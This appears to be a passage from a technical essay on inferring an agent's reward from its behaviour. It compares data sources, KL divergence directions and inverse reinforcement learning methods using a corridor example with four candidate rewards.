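They also prove that anything computed from the data inherits its ambiguity. For instance, episode length can be computed from a trajectory, so comparing lengths can never separate two rewards that trajectories don't separate. The reverse is not true, and each step of summarising can merge more rewards. In the corridors, with D included:

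| What the investigator records over many runs | Groups of rewards that look the same |
|---|---|
| Episode length | A, B, C and D together |
| Walking or jumping | A, C and D together; B alone |
| Visited states | B and D together; A alone; C alone |
| Walking or jumping, with visited states | Each reward alone |

A record of how the agent moves can be used to tell B from D, and a record of the states it visits can be used to tell A, C and D apart. Neither record contains all the information in the other. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources always leaves less ambiguity than using either alone. But they also observe that most of the data sources they studied have similar kinds of ambiguity within a fixed environment, and suggest that data from several environments could reduce this ambiguity.

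Changing the environment can also make an undetected difference matter. Suppose the action whose two results were equally likely now leads to the first cell 90% of the time. Rewards of 1 and 1 still average 1, but rewards of 2 and 0 now average 1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the learned reward may depend on the next state, the data can leave its average value completely unconstrained wherever the new environment's transitions differ from the old ones.

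### The direction of KL divergence

KL divergence between two distributions depends on the direction in which it is computed, and the choice of direction can change which goal is inferred. The divergence from the target to the agents averages over what the target does. It is large if the agents rarely do something that the target often does, but extra behaviour by the agents increases it only slightly. It therefore favours candidates whose agents cover all the target's behaviours. The divergence from the agents to the target averages over what the agents do. It is large if the agents often do something that the target rarely does, so it favours candidates whose agents concentrate on some of the target's behaviours.

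In the corridors, suppose the investigator pools all the runs on C and compares state-action pairs. Each of the target's pairs has half the probability under C that it has under the target, so the divergence from the target to C is $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The divergence from the target to A or B is infinite, because each lacks some of the target's pairs. In the other direction, all three divergences are infinite, because the agents trained on each reward do something the target never does. The investigator therefore infers C only by using the first direction, which favours covering, and only by pooling the runs first, because the divergence from the target to any single run that goes left is infinite.

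In another example, the target reaches the left and right objects in 49.5% of episodes each and runs out of time in the remaining 1%. Agents trained on "right object" reach the right object in 98% of episodes, reach the left one in 1%, and run out of time in 1%. Agents trained on "either object" have learned badly and reach each object in a third of episodes.

| Direction | "Right object" | "Either object", badly trained | Closest |
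|---|---|---|---|
| From target to agents | 1.59 | 0.36 | "either object" |
| From agents to target | 0.63 | 0.91 | "right object" |

"Either object" seems the better description of this target, and the divergence from target to agents identifies it despite the bad training. The divergence from agents to target is more useful when the target varies only between equally good routes to one goal, as when it could pass the obstacle on either side.

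Likelihood methods use the KL divergence from target to agents, which rare events can dominate. Kelly and colleagues describe a comparison of three distances on data contaminated with observations from a different source. Maximum mean discrepancy did better than the Wasserstein distance and KL divergence at the various levels of contamination. This may be a reason to prefer it for a target that occasionally malfunctions, though the comparison did not involve trained agents.

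### Inverse reinforcement learning as a choice of dissimilarity

Inferring rewards from behaviour involves the same choice, even when it isn't described as one. In *Training Parsers by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Neu and Szepesvári (2008) treat the problem as a search for a reward whose optimal behaviour is close enough to an expert's. They argue that methods differ mainly in how they define "close enough". They write this definition as a dissimilarity function $J(r;D)$ of the reward $r$ and the recorded trajectories $D$, and put five methods in this form.

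| Method | What it minimises |
|---|---|
| Projection | Distance between average feature counts |
| Multiplicative weights | How much more the optimal agent scores than the expert on the reward, with no negative feature weights |
| Max-margin planning | A similar score gap, with a handicap on state-action pairs the expert often visits and a penalty on large weights |
| Policy matching | Squared difference in action probabilities, averaged over the expert's states |
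| Maximum entropy | KL divergence from the expert's trajectories to the model's |

Policy matching is a form of action agreement, projection compares summary statistics, and maximum entropy is a trajectory likelihood. The score gap compares scores rather than behaviour, as value-weighted action distances do under a candidate reward. In the corridors, suppose an object is worth 1 and each penalised step subtracts 0.01 from the score. The target's walk to the right is optimal under C, so C has a gap of zero. The gap is 0.08 under B, for eight walking steps, and 1 under A. The score gap therefore selects C and ranks B second and A last. Action agreement also selects C but ranks A above B. A reward of zero everywhere would also have a gap of zero, which is why max-margin planning adds the handicap.

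Neu and Szepesvári describe policy matching in full in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (2012). The method adjusts a reward, computes a nearly optimal policy for it, and compares that policy's actions with the expert's. This resembles testing candidate rewards with trained agents, but the method calculates the policy from a known environment, so there is no training noise. Fitting a policy directly to the expert's actions gives poor results in states the expert avoids, where there is little data. A reward can help because it determines what a good agent would do in those states. In two artificial domains, the method was more reliable and efficient than some earlier methods.

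They also point out that the result of matching feature counts depends on the units of the features. Suppose the features in the corridors are whether the agent reaches the right object (0 or 1) and the share of corridor cells it crosses by walking. On average, C is 0.5 from the target and B is 1, so C is closer. If reaching the right object counts as 10 instead of 1, C is 5 away and B is still 1 away, so B is closer. Of the five methods, only policy matching and maximum entropy avoid this problem, because they compare probabilities.

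*Training Parsers* applied these methods, and a simpler one called the perceptron, to parsing English sentences. A series of actions builds a sentence's grammatical tree, and the reward is a score for each grammar rule. After about 30,000 hours of computing, max-margin planning, maximum entropy and policy matching did significantly better than the other three. Policy matching reduced errors by 26.46% on a single test set and maximum entropy by 20.73%, but the difference between them was not significant in cross-validation, which repeats the test on different parts of the data.

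These results show that the choice of method matters in practice, but not which measure best recovers a goal. The methods also differ in how they search for the reward, and the researchers scored the trees that the parsers produced, with no known true reward to recover. Kangasrääsiö and Kaski had known rewards in their grid worlds, but they compared ways of computing a likelihood from path length alone.

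A direct test would be to train many target policies on known rewards, compare them with the same candidate-trained agents under every measure, and count how often each measure selects the right reward. The test should then be repeated with the right reward removed from the candidates, because the measures are most likely to disagree then.

### Choosing, reporting several or combining

One response is to choose the measure according to what the investigator wants to predict. Skalse and colleagues make this precise by treating the ambiguity in a data source as harmless for a particular use if all the rewards that fit the data give the same result in that use. For example, an investigator who only wants to know where the target will go in the corridors can compare visited states and accept B, which predicts this correctly. To find out whether the target will wear out the floor by jumping, the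 investigator should compare actions instead.

Kelly and colleagues similarly advise summarising the features relevant to the analysis and ignoring the rest in simulation-based inference generally. Summaries may make the inference more robust if they discard only irrelevant details. The investigator should choose the measure before seeing the results, because it is otherwise easy to pick one that gives the expected goal. This approach also answers a narrower question than "What does the target want?" For example, B predicts the target's route in the corridors, but an agent trained on B would take a detour to avoid walking, and the target probably wouldn't.

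Reporting several measures keeps more of the evidence. In the corridors, they would show that the target moves like agents trained on C and goes where agents trained on B go, which together suggests D, a goal that was not on the list. If a correct candidate's agents behave consistently, it should come out closest, or tied for closest, on every measure. A clear disagreement between measures is therefore a reason to look for a missing candidate, though it can also result from training noise, as it would if the target were one of C's runs. Agreement is weaker evidence when the measures miss the same differences in behaviour. For example, visited states and the object reached will usually agree in the corridors, because one almost determines the other.

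The investigator can also combine the measures into one distance:

$$D=w\,D_{\text{actions}}+(1-w)\,D_{\text{states}}$$

With equal weights, the average distances are 0.50 for A, 0.44 for B and 0.25 for C. C is closest when the weight $w$ on actions is above about 0.35, and B is closest below that. A combined distance is zero only if both parts are zero, so it is a stricter test of an exact match than either part. For imperfect matches, however, choosing a weight replaces choosing a measure, and reporting only the combined distance makes that choice harder to notice.

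It seems best to report the measures separately and use their disagreements to find new candidates. In the corridor example, this would mean training a few agents on D and comparing them with the target again. D would then be closest or tied on every measure, whatever their weights, and C would be the only serious alternative. Blocking the right corridor would not distinguish C from D if the target stopped there, but moving the left object much closer to the start should, because agents trained on C would then have a reason to go left.
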